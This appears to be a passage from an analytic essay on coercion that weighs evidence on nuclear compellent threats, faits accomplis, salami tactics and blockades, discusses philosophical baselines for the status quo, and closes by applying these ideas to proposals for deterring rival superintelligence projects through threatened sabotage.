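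| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Known risk | No |

Three in ten is close to the success rate Sechser and Fuhrmann found for compellent threats of all kinds when they counted only threats that worked without force as successes. By that test, the threat to Japan would be a failure, because the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima, and the nuclear rate would fall to two in ten. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), the version published in *Security Studies*, keeps the same theory, but its abstract no longer gives a success rate.

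The number of cases depends heavily on what counts as a threat. Perkovich (2026) notes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the United States had made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts, using a looser definition, found at least five American cases, including ones in 1973 and 1980. Downes and Glaser left out many well-known episodes, such as the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, because the threats were deterrent. They also left out the end of the Korean War. President Eisenhower later said that nuclear threats had brought China to terms, but historians have found no good evidence that anyone delivered them.

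### Known risks and surprises

All else equal, a nuclear threat should work better if the challenger has more at stake than the target and would suffer less in a nuclear war. Downes and Glaser argue that all else is rarely equal, because both sides usually know their relative stakes and vulnerability before the crisis begins. At each step, a state that has too little at stake or is too weak can drop out. Those that remain are fairly evenly matched, so their arsenals no longer predict who will win. Each side can still learn during the crisis how much the other cares. Downes and Glaser expect this learning to decide the outcome, and they predict a mix of successes and failures.

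A threat can also take the target by surprise. Suppose a state would lose 20 by giving in and expects to lose 15 in a conventional war, so it refuses. If it then discovers that the challenger has a nuclear weapon and that it would lose 100 in the war, it should give in. A state that knew about the weapon from the start, and believed the challenger would use it, would have refused only if it had more than 100 at stake, so reminding it of the weapon should make no difference. Downes and Glaser therefore expect a large nuclear advantage to help when the threat is a surprise.

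Japan in 1945 is perhaps the clearest case of a nuclear threat used to demand a change. Its leaders did not know that the atomic bomb existed until the United States used it, and President Truman then promised more attacks if they did not surrender. They had little doubt that he meant it, but the cabinet remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. The Soviet Union had also just invaded Manchuria, and historians still disagree about whether the bomb or the invasion did more to bring about the surrender.

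In 1956 the Soviet Union made a surprise threat to use rockets against Britain and France over their attack on Egypt. It had less at stake than they did and no means of carrying out a nuclear attack on them. Both governments called off the operation, but almost all scholars credit American economic pressure rather than the Soviet threat.

The record fits the theory loosely. If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the other six. A single disputed case could change that comparison, and the theory predicts mixed results, which almost any record would fit. The individual cases are more useful for seeing what defenders did.

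### Berlin, 1958–61

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, and he renewed the demand in 1961. The Soviet Union wanted to change the status quo, which the Western powers could preserve just by staying.

Downes and Glaser count the 1958 and 1961 episodes as compellence, although Soviet leaders said they would use nuclear weapons only if the West did so first, which sounds like deterrence. The Soviets also tested more than twenty nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and about fifty in the autumn of 1961. If they had tried to force the garrison out, the West's best option might have been to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviets were promising to retaliate if it did.

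Khrushchev never pushed the crisis that far. He extended his deadlines and eventually dropped them. He also threatened to sign a treaty giving East Germany control of the routes to Berlin. The Western powers would then have had to decide whether to force their way across a frontier, which Khrushchev saw as an advantage, but he never signed the treaty. American officials concluded that he was bluffing.

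The West relied on more than its garrison of 12,000. In July 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and a larger army, and he later called up reservists. After the Berlin Wall went up, he sent about 1,500 more troops to the city. According to *Threading the Needle*, Khrushchev warned an American visitor, John McCloy, that he would answer every new American division in Germany with two of his own. In October, a senior Pentagon official announced that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

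These measures may have helped in 1961, but they cannot explain why the first ultimatum lapsed in 1959, when the United States had not mobilised on a similar scale. American nuclear superiority is a more likely explanation because it lasted throughout both crises. It did not stop Khrushchev from making either demand, but it may have made him reluctant to enforce them.

The garrison also needed a powerful army and nuclear arsenal behind it, because a tripwire force deters an attack only if the attack would bring in larger forces. Berlin is good evidence that a defender can hold out without matching every step the challenger takes, but not that a small garrison would have been enough if the West had been unable to fight a larger war.

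### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Downes and Glaser, like Schelling, treat this demand as compellence, though scholars disagree about which side was defending the status quo.

The threat partly surprised Khrushchev, who had expected to have the missiles working before anyone noticed them and so had given little thought to a nuclear crisis. When Kennedy announced a blockade, he also raised the alert level of American forces. Two days later, American nuclear forces went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level.

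Khrushchev was defiant at first, but he did not answer with a larger threat, such as one against Berlin. On 25 October, before news of DEFCON 2 had reached him, he decided to offer to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He mainly feared that the Americans would invade and that the fighting would turn nuclear.

Khrushchev's terms changed with his estimate of the danger. After he learned about DEFCON 2, he wrote to Kennedy asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, he also asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy agreed to both but kept the Turkish part secret.

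The United States had a much larger arsenal, but Kennedy too feared a nuclear war, in which he thought his country would lose far more than it had at stake in Cuba. Ruiz and Preble studied declassified records of this and other crises, and argue that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. Downes and Glaser conclude that the fear of war compelled both Kennedy and Khrushchev to make concessions.

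The Cuban missile crisis shows that a nuclear threat can make a state give up something it already has, but Kennedy had to run a risk that frightened him and then make concessions to secure Soviet compliance. His promise not to invade Cuba was both a concession and an assurance, and without it Khrushchev would have had less reason to comply.

### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. The two sides fought again on a larger scale two weeks later. Mao Zedong apparently meant to discourage Soviet provocations and then stop, but Soviet leaders feared a much larger attack. They made nuclear threats to deter such an attack, then made more threats to demand that China resume border talks.

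In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. Mao did not think the Soviets cared enough about the border to start a war, and he ignored them. In August, Soviet diplomats asked the United States and other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The director of the CIA told reporters about the inquiries on 27 August.

This time China took the threat seriously. The Communist Party ordered plans for a mass evacuation of the cities, told residents to dig shelters and mobilised the border provinces. On 11 September, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport. Zhou warned him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear facilities as war and fight to the end. China tested two nuclear weapons late that month.

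China answered the Soviet threat with threats of its own but still gave way. On 7 October it agreed to talks and dropped its condition that the Soviets first admit that "unequal treaties" had created the border. Downes and Glaser count this as a success because the Soviets had demanded only talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a "feeble" success because China conceded nothing once the talks began.

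Both descriptions seem fair. The Soviets succeeded with a demand that required very little of China, as Sechser's bargaining model would predict when a challenger asks less of a determined target. They also had nuclear superiority throughout the crisis, but Mao gave it little weight until they persuaded him that they might use their nuclear weapons.

Soviet leaders may have been bluffing. A Soviet journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities, but Perkovich points out that the article ended by saying there were no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow. He also quotes the historian Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a strike. The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho has suggested that China also changed its policy because President Nixon was seeking better relations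 and Chinese officials thought border talks would help. Cho accepts, though, that the August threat had an immediate effect.

### Nixon's alert, October 1969

That same year, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to accept a peace settlement. He wrote to its leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no breakthrough by 1 November. Ho refused, so Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring North Vietnam. From 13 to 30 October, the United States put more bombers on alert and flew B-52s carrying nuclear weapons in circles over the polar ice.

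Nixon wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice the alert, so he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff. He also never made clear what he wanted the Soviets to do, so they could have taken the alert as a warning about their dispute with China. They did not match it or change their policy, and the war continued.

Historians call this the "madman alert" because Nixon hoped to seem reckless enough to start a nuclear war. The alert is poor evidence about whether recklessness works, since even a terrified government cannot comply with a demand it doesn't understand. It does show that a frightening action can be useless when nothing connects it to the demand, as Schelling warned.

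### Does it help to seem mad?

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested whether political leaders gain from seeming reckless by comparing leaders according to how mad others perceived them to be. Perceived madness made it harder to deter challenges in the first place. In crises, it sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. McManus later corrected an error in one variable, which changed the estimates in all the main regressions but few of the conclusions.

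The assurance dilemma that Pauly described may explain the mixed results. In *Crazy Like a Fox? Evaluating the Limits of the Madman Theory*, a summary of this research, McManus explains that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

Suppose a target would lose 10 by complying with a demand and 30 if the challenger attacked. The table gives invented probabilities for three challengers.

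| Challenger seems | Chance of attack if target refuses | Chance of attack if target complies | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 30% | 0% | 9 | 10 |
| Slightly mad | 50% | 5% | 15 | 11.5 |
| Very mad | 90% | 60% | 27 | 28 |

Only the slightly mad challenger gets its way, because the target does not quite believe a sane challenger's threat and has too little reason to expect peace from a very mad one.

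*Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) is more favourable to the strategy. In five survey experiments, Schwartz found that perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign opponents, but also did them significant harm at home, which could cancel the benefit. A leader whose own public wants a different policy or a different leader is poorly placed to frighten others.

A leader can also make a threat more believable by giving up control, without seeming mad. In survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that threats relying on automated launch systems could be more credible than ones that left the decision to a person. Schelling's roulette box follows the same logic and has the same drawback, which is that nobody may be able to stop the machine if it makes a mistake.

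A reputation for recklessness can help a challenger, but the advantage seems modest and the recklessness easy to overdo. Such a reputation may hurt a defender, if McManus is right that it makes challenges more likely.

### Russia's threats to keep others out of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and has made nuclear threats throughout the war. *Russian Brinkmanship, the War in Ukraine, and NATO Responses*, a policy brief from CIDP at Queen's University in Canada, identifies two periods when the threats were clearest. At the start of the war, Russia used them to try to keep NATO from intervening and to limit NATO's help to Ukraine. In September and October 2022, it used them to support its claim to Ukrainian land.

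Russia's early threats over Ukraine were deterrent. When President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later, he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher level of readiness.

NATO governments mostly did not respond to Russia's nuclear threats with their own. Perkovich reports that the Biden administration made no nuclear gestures and did not use the stock phrase "all options are on the table". France was a partial exception. In March 2022 it quietly sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to sea, putting three of its four on patrol, and expected Russia to notice. Perkovich interprets this as a show of resolve, though France made no accompanying threat.

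NATO has not joined the fighting, but it might have stayed out even without Putin's threats, because Russia has nuclear weapons. The threats' effect on military aid is easier to see. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that they limited American support under President Biden but had lost much of their effect by late 2025. In *Vladimir Putin’s endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, Blank (2025) judges that they only partly deterred Western countries.

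Repetition probably weakened Russia's nuclear threats. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 of them between the invasion of Ukraine and December 2024. Perkovich thinks that nearly all were allusions to Russia's power or symbolic gestures. In his view, a credible threat should include a clear demand, come from a leader who can order a nuclear attack, and be accompanied by physical preparations. The circumstances should also be dire enough to explain the risk. He considered only one episode serious, in September and October 2022.

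### Russia's threats over annexed land

By September 2022, Russian forces were losing ground in the north-east and were at risk of losing their position around Kherson in the south. Russia announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. Putin promised to defend Russian territory with every weapon available and added, "This is not a bluff".

In form, this was a threat to deter Ukraine from attacking Russia, but it had much in common with compellence. Ukraine did not accept that the land was Russian. To comply, it would have had to stop an offensive already under way and leave Russia with territory Russia had taken that year.

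American officials were alarmed. According to Perkovich, intelligence agencies told Biden there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) cites an assessment of "fifty percent or higher".

The United States did not respond with a nuclear threat. According to the newsletter article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned the Russian defence minister in October that if Russia used nuclear weapons, the United States would reconsider the limits on its own role in Ukraine. China and India also spoke against the use of nuclear weapons, and in November the G20 declared even threatening to use them "inadmissible". Russia therefore stood to lose foreign support that it valued,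 in addition to any losses in a wider war.

Ukraine kept advancing and recovered the city of Kherson in November. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this does not prove the threat was empty, because the collapse that worried American officials never happened. Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River in reasonable order and kept Crimea.

Nobody outside the Russian government knows why it held back. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, examined the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons, including fear of the consequences and moral norms. He concluded that, without verifiable evidence, all of them could explain the episode to some degree. The episode is therefore consistent with the view that a defender need not match a nuclear threat, but it cannot show that the American response caused Russia's restraint.

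*The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the threat. Russia's doctrine at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war only if the existence of the state was in danger, but Russia could have avoided defeat at any time by withdrawing. Podvig suggests that Russia annexed the regions partly to make losing them look like a threat to its existence, and that few other governments were persuaded. In November 2024 Russia broadened the doctrine to include critical threats to its territorial integrity.

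Russia has had even less success using nuclear threats to make Ukraine give up land it still holds. Downes and Glaser listed no Russian compellent threat over Ukraine in their working paper, but they warned that Putin might make one if the war went badly. They thought such a threat could win limited concessions because Putin had so much at stake. Podvig judged in 2026 that nuclear weapons had not been an effective instrument of coercion in the war.

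Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, argues that Russian setbacks and Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia have made nuclear threats more credible again. Some of those strikes hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Stulberg suggests that if Russia fears losing its nuclear forces bit by bit, it may see more reason to use some of them first.

In August 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine* relayed reports that some officials in Moscow saw nuclear weapons as a possible last resort. Pandey's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Could Use Tactical Nuclear Weapons In Ukraine* reports that Russia was considering heavier conventional strikes instead. In October, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) assessed that Putin did not want a nuclear war and was raising the threat of one to "bully and coerce".

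## How do challengers take things without making a demand?

Every challenger in Sechser's dataset made a demand and then waited for an answer. In a fait accompli, a challenger instead takes what it wants quickly, without a prior demand, and leaves the holder to decide whether to fight for its return. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the American political scientist Dan Altman explains the tactic with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force, or threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

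A holder can ignore a demand and keep what it has, but once a challenger has seized something, the holder must act to get it back. To do so without a war, it must compel the challenger to return what it took, with all the difficulties over deadlines and assurances that Schelling described, while the challenger only has to deter the holder from retaking it by force.

The challenger still risks a war, and a reckless challenger will accept that risk more readily. But the challenger doesn't have to convince anyone beforehand that it would go to war if refused. Altman points out that a challenger doesn't need credibility to take something, though credibility helps it keep what it took. He adds that the tactic suits only limited aims, since the challenger hopes the holder will prefer the loss to a fight.

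### Crimea in 2014

Russia took Crimea in 2014 without first demanding it or threatening to attack Ukraine if it refused. On 27 February, soldiers without insignia occupied the regional parliament. Over the next few weeks they surrounded Ukrainian bases, while President Putin denied that they were Russian troops. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March, two days after a referendum that Ukraine and most Western governments rejected. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022), an interview with a US Army officer, puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million people and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

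Ukraine could then accept the loss or attack a much stronger army. Western sanctions did not make Russia leave. Russia only had to stay where it was. By 2022, American officials feared it might use nuclear weapons if it was about to lose Crimea.

Ukraine had troops in Crimea, so a garrison does not always prevent a seizure. The government in Kyiv had only just taken office, and most of the surrounded troops did not fight. Unlike the West Berlin garrison, they had no powerful allies committed to fighting for them.

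### How often states seize territory

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, found that between 1918 and 2016 states seized land by fait accompli 112 times but gained it through public threats only 13 times. These are counts of gains, so they do not show that a seizure is more likely to succeed than a demand. They also leave out private threats, but those would have to account for about a hundred more transfers of territory to close the gap, and such transfers are hard to hide.

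Challengers tend to choose places where the holder's claim or commitment is unclear. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land seizures since 1918 targeted such places, either islands awkwardly placed between two countries or land where the border was ambiguous. He argues that challengers are more likely to attempt these seizures because they are more likely to get away with them without starting a war.

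The usual method of conquest has also changed. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. More recently they have tended to seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, which makes war less likely. Drawing on Altman's research, Colas counts 65 limited seizures since 1945 but only four attempts to absorb an entire state by force.

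Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of the book, small seizures have become the main form of conquest, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945. The motives often involve image, domestic politics or military officers' ambitions. A threat to punish the whole country may do little to deter an officer who expects to be promoted.

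Seizing an island has been fairly safe. In his 2018 talk, Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third party had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure in the century before the talk.

Nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent seizures either. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to recover them.

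### Getting it back

Threats seldom reverse a seizure. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Onishi (2023) searched Sechser's data for threats made between 1946 and 2001 to undo a fait accompli. The ten threats Onishi counted include some over matters other than land, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal. Only one succeeded, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. A third of all compellent threats in the same period succeeded.

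All nine failed threats led to fighting. In six cases, the side that made the threat later restored the status quo by force, as Britain did in the Falklands. A seizure can therefore be reversed even when the threat fails, but the former holder may have to fight a war to do it.

Onishi's explanation is a selection effect. A government that expects the holder to fight and win will usually not attempt a seizure, so the governments that do attempt one tend to be optimistic. In five of the nine failures, the government that had changed the status quo thought its opponent was unwilling to use force. In seven, some of them the same cases, it thought it could cope with a war. These beliefs were hard to change. The United States repeatedly warned Argentina that Britain was preparing to fight and would win, but Argentina's leaders did not believe it. They had seized the islands without planning how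 to defend them if Britain tried to retake them.

Success can also make retreat harder. The Argentine junta had planned to expel the British garrison and officials, withdraw its own troops and negotiate over the islands' future. But the occupation was so popular at home that the head of the junta declared that Argentina would never leave. Giving up the islands would then have threatened the regime's survival.

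Ten cases are too few for a precise success rate, and Onishi looked only at military threats. Schelling described an attempt that succeeded without a military threat. In 1945 French troops occupied part of north-western Italy, which France meant to annex, and warned their allies that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped supplying the French army until it withdrew. France depended completely on American supplies, so it gave way.

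A state that loses territory can also respond by seizing territory itself. Altman suggests that if China took only the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan might occupy the smaller ones. Japan could do this without attacking the Chinese troops, but it would not regain the largest island.

### Taking a little at a time

A challenger can also use salami tactics, taking something in pieces that are each too small to fight over. Schelling illustrates this with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then starts to wade. Before long he is swimming, and his parents are only telling him not to go out of sight.

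A challenger can take something in pieces that are each too small to justify the risk of war. Suppose a defender holds something worth 50, would lose 1,000 in a war, and runs a 1% risk of war whenever it resists. Its expected loss from resisting is 10, so it should resist an attempt to take the whole thing. But if the challenger takes a fiftieth at a time, each piece is worth only 1, and a defender that considers each piece separately will never resist. It will lose everything, even though each decision seemed right at the time. If resisting the first attempt would prevent all the later ones, the defender should resist at once.

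*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the strategy in its title as a series of faits accomplis that may snowball, and contrasts it with isolated gains such as China's recovery of Hong Kong. A single step can be as minor as a longer patrol route or a new fortification, and the defender may not know whether more will follow.

Small steps also give the challenger an excuse. Schelling remarked that a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A challenger can send a patrol across and, if it meets resistance, say it got lost. If nobody stops the patrol, the challenger can send a larger one and treat the first as a precedent.

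Taking something without demanding it first avoids most of the difficulties of compellence. The challenger doesn't have to say how much it wants or set a deadline. Because the holder never has to agree to anything, it doesn't have to believe the challenger's promise to stop or give in publicly to an ultimatum.

China used a similar approach in the South China Sea, where it built artificial islands on disputed reefs. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, about to become US secretary of state, said China would have to stop building and would not be allowed access to the islands. By then the United States was making the compellent demand, and China kept the islands.

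Salami tactics can fail if the challenger misjudges what the defender will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake in Cuba. He also suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response.

### Blockade

A blockade usually comes with a demand, so it is still a form of compellence, but it avoids some of the usual problems. Schelling compared it to a landlord turning off the water and electricity to make a tenant leave. If the landlord drags the family out, he may provoke a violent response. If he cuts off the utilities, nobody is hurt on the first day, and the tenant has to decide how long to put up with it.

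A blockade does harm slowly, so the blockader does not have to threaten one terrible act that nobody believes it would carry out. There is also no obvious moment at which it might back down. The other side may have to use force first to break through.

The target can sometimes force that choice back on the challenger. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes from western Germany to West Berlin. Western troops might have had to fight their way through on the ground, so the Western powers supplied the city by air. The Soviet Union could stop the planes only by attacking them, which it was unwilling to do, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949.

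### What protects a defender

A clear line makes it harder for a challenger to take a little and claim that nothing has changed, but it also shows the challenger how far it can safely go. Altman, who studied the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, argues that states in a crisis look for gaps in each other's red lines and take as much as they can without openly firing. The defender cannot close every gap by making more commitments. Schelling warned that if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world, the resolutions would lose their value.

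He suggested that a defender who cannot draw a clear line might instead gain a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably. A challenger would then be less sure which small steps were safe. But the defender may sometimes attack a patrol that really was lost.

Troops or guards stationed on a territory can make it impossible to seize without an open attack. Altman thinks such tripwire forces are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and that their absence from the Senkakus is a serious weakness for Japan. But if Japan sent forces there, China might treat the move as a provocation or as a fait accompli by Japan. He expects Japan to have less opportunity to send them as China grows stronger. American troops might deter China more effectively, but the United States might not think the islands were worth the risk.

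Colas reports that most places seized since 1990 had no garrison. This may exaggerate how much garrisons deter seizures because, as he notes, states are more likely to station troops in places they value. A challenger might avoid those places even if they had no garrison, because it would expect the holder to fight for them.

Early detection gives the defender a chance to act before the challenger has settled in. Colas cites Altman's finding that a vigorous military response during a seizure often makes it fail. In 1962 an American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba before they were finished. Altman warns that even a short absence can be risky. If severe weather forced other countries to evacuate their outposts in the Spratly Islands, China could occupy them without firing a shot. Constant watching is expensive, and a defender that reacts within minutes has little time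 to find out whether it is facing an invasion or a mistake.

An automatic response removes the challenger's hope that the defender will hesitate. In 1940 the Swiss army told every soldier that Switzerland would fight if attacked, and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without orders from the government, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling thought such arrangements might help deter an attack but could also be quite dangerous. If the attack turned out to be a false alarm, or the government had made peace, officers might not believe a genuine order to stop.

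The danger of an automatic response depends on what it does. Suppose a holding is worth 10 units and a false alarm would cause a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a year, false alarms do 1 unit of harm a year on average. The system is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of losing the holding by more than 10 percentage points. If the system only locks a door, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm. At the same rate of false alarms, that system needs to reduce the yearly chance of losing the holding by only 0.01 percentage points.

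Locking a door is a form of denial, but a challenger that does not mind punishment can keep trying. If a defence stops 90% of attempts, a challenger that loses nothing by failing has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The defender therefore has to make failure hurt the challenger, take away its means to try again or build a defence that almost never fails.

Denial is also expensive for a defender with many remote territories. Britain kept only a small force in the Falklands and was planning to shrink its navy to save money, which encouraged Argentina to think Britain would not fight for the islands. Altman recommends concentrating on deterring and reversing faits accomplis rather than defending against them. That may be sensible for a state that could lose an island for a few weeks without serious harm, but it is much riskier if the loss would leave the defender unable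 to fight back.

The low success rate of demands therefore does not show that holdings are safe. Suppose challengers want 100 things. They demand 40 and get 12, and they seize the other 60 and keep 45. Only 30% of their demands succeed, but the holders lose 57 things. A reputation for refusing demands might even make seizures more common, since a challenger that expects a refusal has less reason to ask.

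## What is the status quo when it is disputed, or when nobody owns the thing yet?

Nobody doubted that Britain held the Falklands before Argentina seized them. In other disputes, each side can point to a different status quo and see itself as the defender, as when Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba.

### Cuba with and without missiles

Who was defending the status quo in the Cuban missile crisis depends on the date from which it is measured. At the start of 1962 there were no Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, so from that date the Soviet Union was the challenger and Kennedy was the defender. By October the missiles were on the island with the Cuban government's consent, and Kennedy becomes the challenger if we start there, because he was demanding a change.

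Sechser and Fuhrmann treated the United States as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis. In the roundtable by Trager and colleagues, Beardsley points out that a researcher could instead treat the situation before the Soviet missiles arrived as the status quo. The Soviet Union would then be a successful challenger, since it got the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey and promise not to invade Cuba. Trager calls this a telling example of how findings might depend on arbitrary coding decisions. Beardsley did not recalculate any results, and Sechser and Fuhrmann did not address the point in their reply.

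Changing this label would hardly affect their main figure. Both countries had nuclear weapons, so the case would still be a success for a nuclear-armed challenger. Even if the Soviet gains did not count as a success, the success rate would fall only from 20% (ten of about 50 attempts) to 18% (nine).

Results from smaller collections of cases depend more on how each case is classified. Onishi found ten threats intended to undo a fait accompli, and only the one over Cuba succeeded. A researcher who thought Cuba was entitled to host the missiles might leave that case out, and would then find that all nine remaining threats had failed.

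The choice of baseline also affects what we can learn from the Cuban case. Dan Reiter, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that the American threat worked partly because the United States was demanding a return to a Cuba without nuclear weapons. He expects nuclear threats to be most credible when a state uses them to demand that an aggressor give back something it has just taken. If he is right, we can infer little from Kennedy's success about challengers who want something new. Onishi's nine failures are only weak evidence against Reiter's view, because Reiter meant open nuclear threats and Britain, for example, made none over the Falklands.

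How long a situation has lasted may matter more than what researchers call it. Sechser and Fuhrmann say in their reply that coercers can usually live without the change they demand, since they have sometimes done so for years. This was true of Khrushchev, who had put up with a Western garrison in Berlin since he came to power, but not of Kennedy, who had known about the missiles for six days when he announced the blockade.

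### Three baselines

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define coercion. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline in his 1969 essay "Coercion", according to Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*. Nozick considered two baselines, what would normally be expected to happen and what morally ought to happen. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a third, the situation before the proposal was made, as typical of accounts that followed Nozick's.

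In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what he is owed. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, so he counted it as a threat.

In a territorial dispute, each baseline can make a different party the defender. Suppose country A held an island for a century until country B seized it last spring. An international court has since awarded the island to country C. If nobody acts, B will keep it.

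| Baseline | Holder | What A is doing when it tells B to leave |
|---|---|---|
| What was | A | Restoring the status quo |
| What is expected | B | Challenging the status quo |
| What is owed | C | Trying to replace one wrongful holder with another |

Nozick's rule lets the recipient's preference decide the baseline, which does not help here because each country prefers the baseline that favours it. Kiener reports that the philosopher David Lyons criticised Nozick for relying on the recipient's preference. Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

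Another philosopher, Alan Wertheimer, thought that several baselines were useful and that which to use depended on what was at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. This fits deterrence well, because the explanations for a holder's advantage rely on different baselines. Schelling's problems of timing depend on who has to move. B can stay where it is, while A and C need a deadline, however good their claims are. Loss aversion depends on what people think of as theirs, so A's citizens may feel the loss of the island most sharply. Other governments deciding whom to support may care most about the court's ruling, which favours C.

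A holder is in the strongest position when all three baselines agree. The Western powers had been in West Berlin since 1945, would remain there if nobody acted, and had a right to be there under wartime agreements, although Khrushchev disputed this. In the South China Sea the baselines conflict. China claims historic rights over most of the sea and occupies the islands it has built there, but in 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for those rights. Reiter thinks there is no clear status quo there, and gives this as one reason why nuclear threats would be unlikely to reverse China's capture of reefs, along with China's large arsenal and the limited American interests involved.

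### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The status quo is even harder to identify when the dispute is about something still being built. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that if a rival seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, a great power would sabotage the project rather than accept the rival's dominance. They argued that the threat of sabotage could deter such projects, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

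In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use an "intelligence recursion" as their main example of a red line. In such a recursion, AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Before a rival starts one, a threat to sabotage it is deterrence, since the rival can comply by not starting. Once the recursion has started, the threat has to make the rival stop, which makes it at least partly compellent. The state making the threat then needs to say how soon the work must stop and how it will check. If it attacks without waiting for an answer, it is using what Schelling called brute force.

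A threat that would deter a project may be too weak to stop one already under way. Suppose a state can spend 20 on a project that would be worth 100, but a rival's sabotage has a 90% chance of ruining it. Before starting, the state expects to gain 10 and spend 20, so it does better not to begin. Once it has spent the 20, stopping would not recover the money and continuing still offers an average gain of 10, so it carries on. To make it stop, the rival would have to add a penalty of more than 11 whenever the sabotage succeeded.

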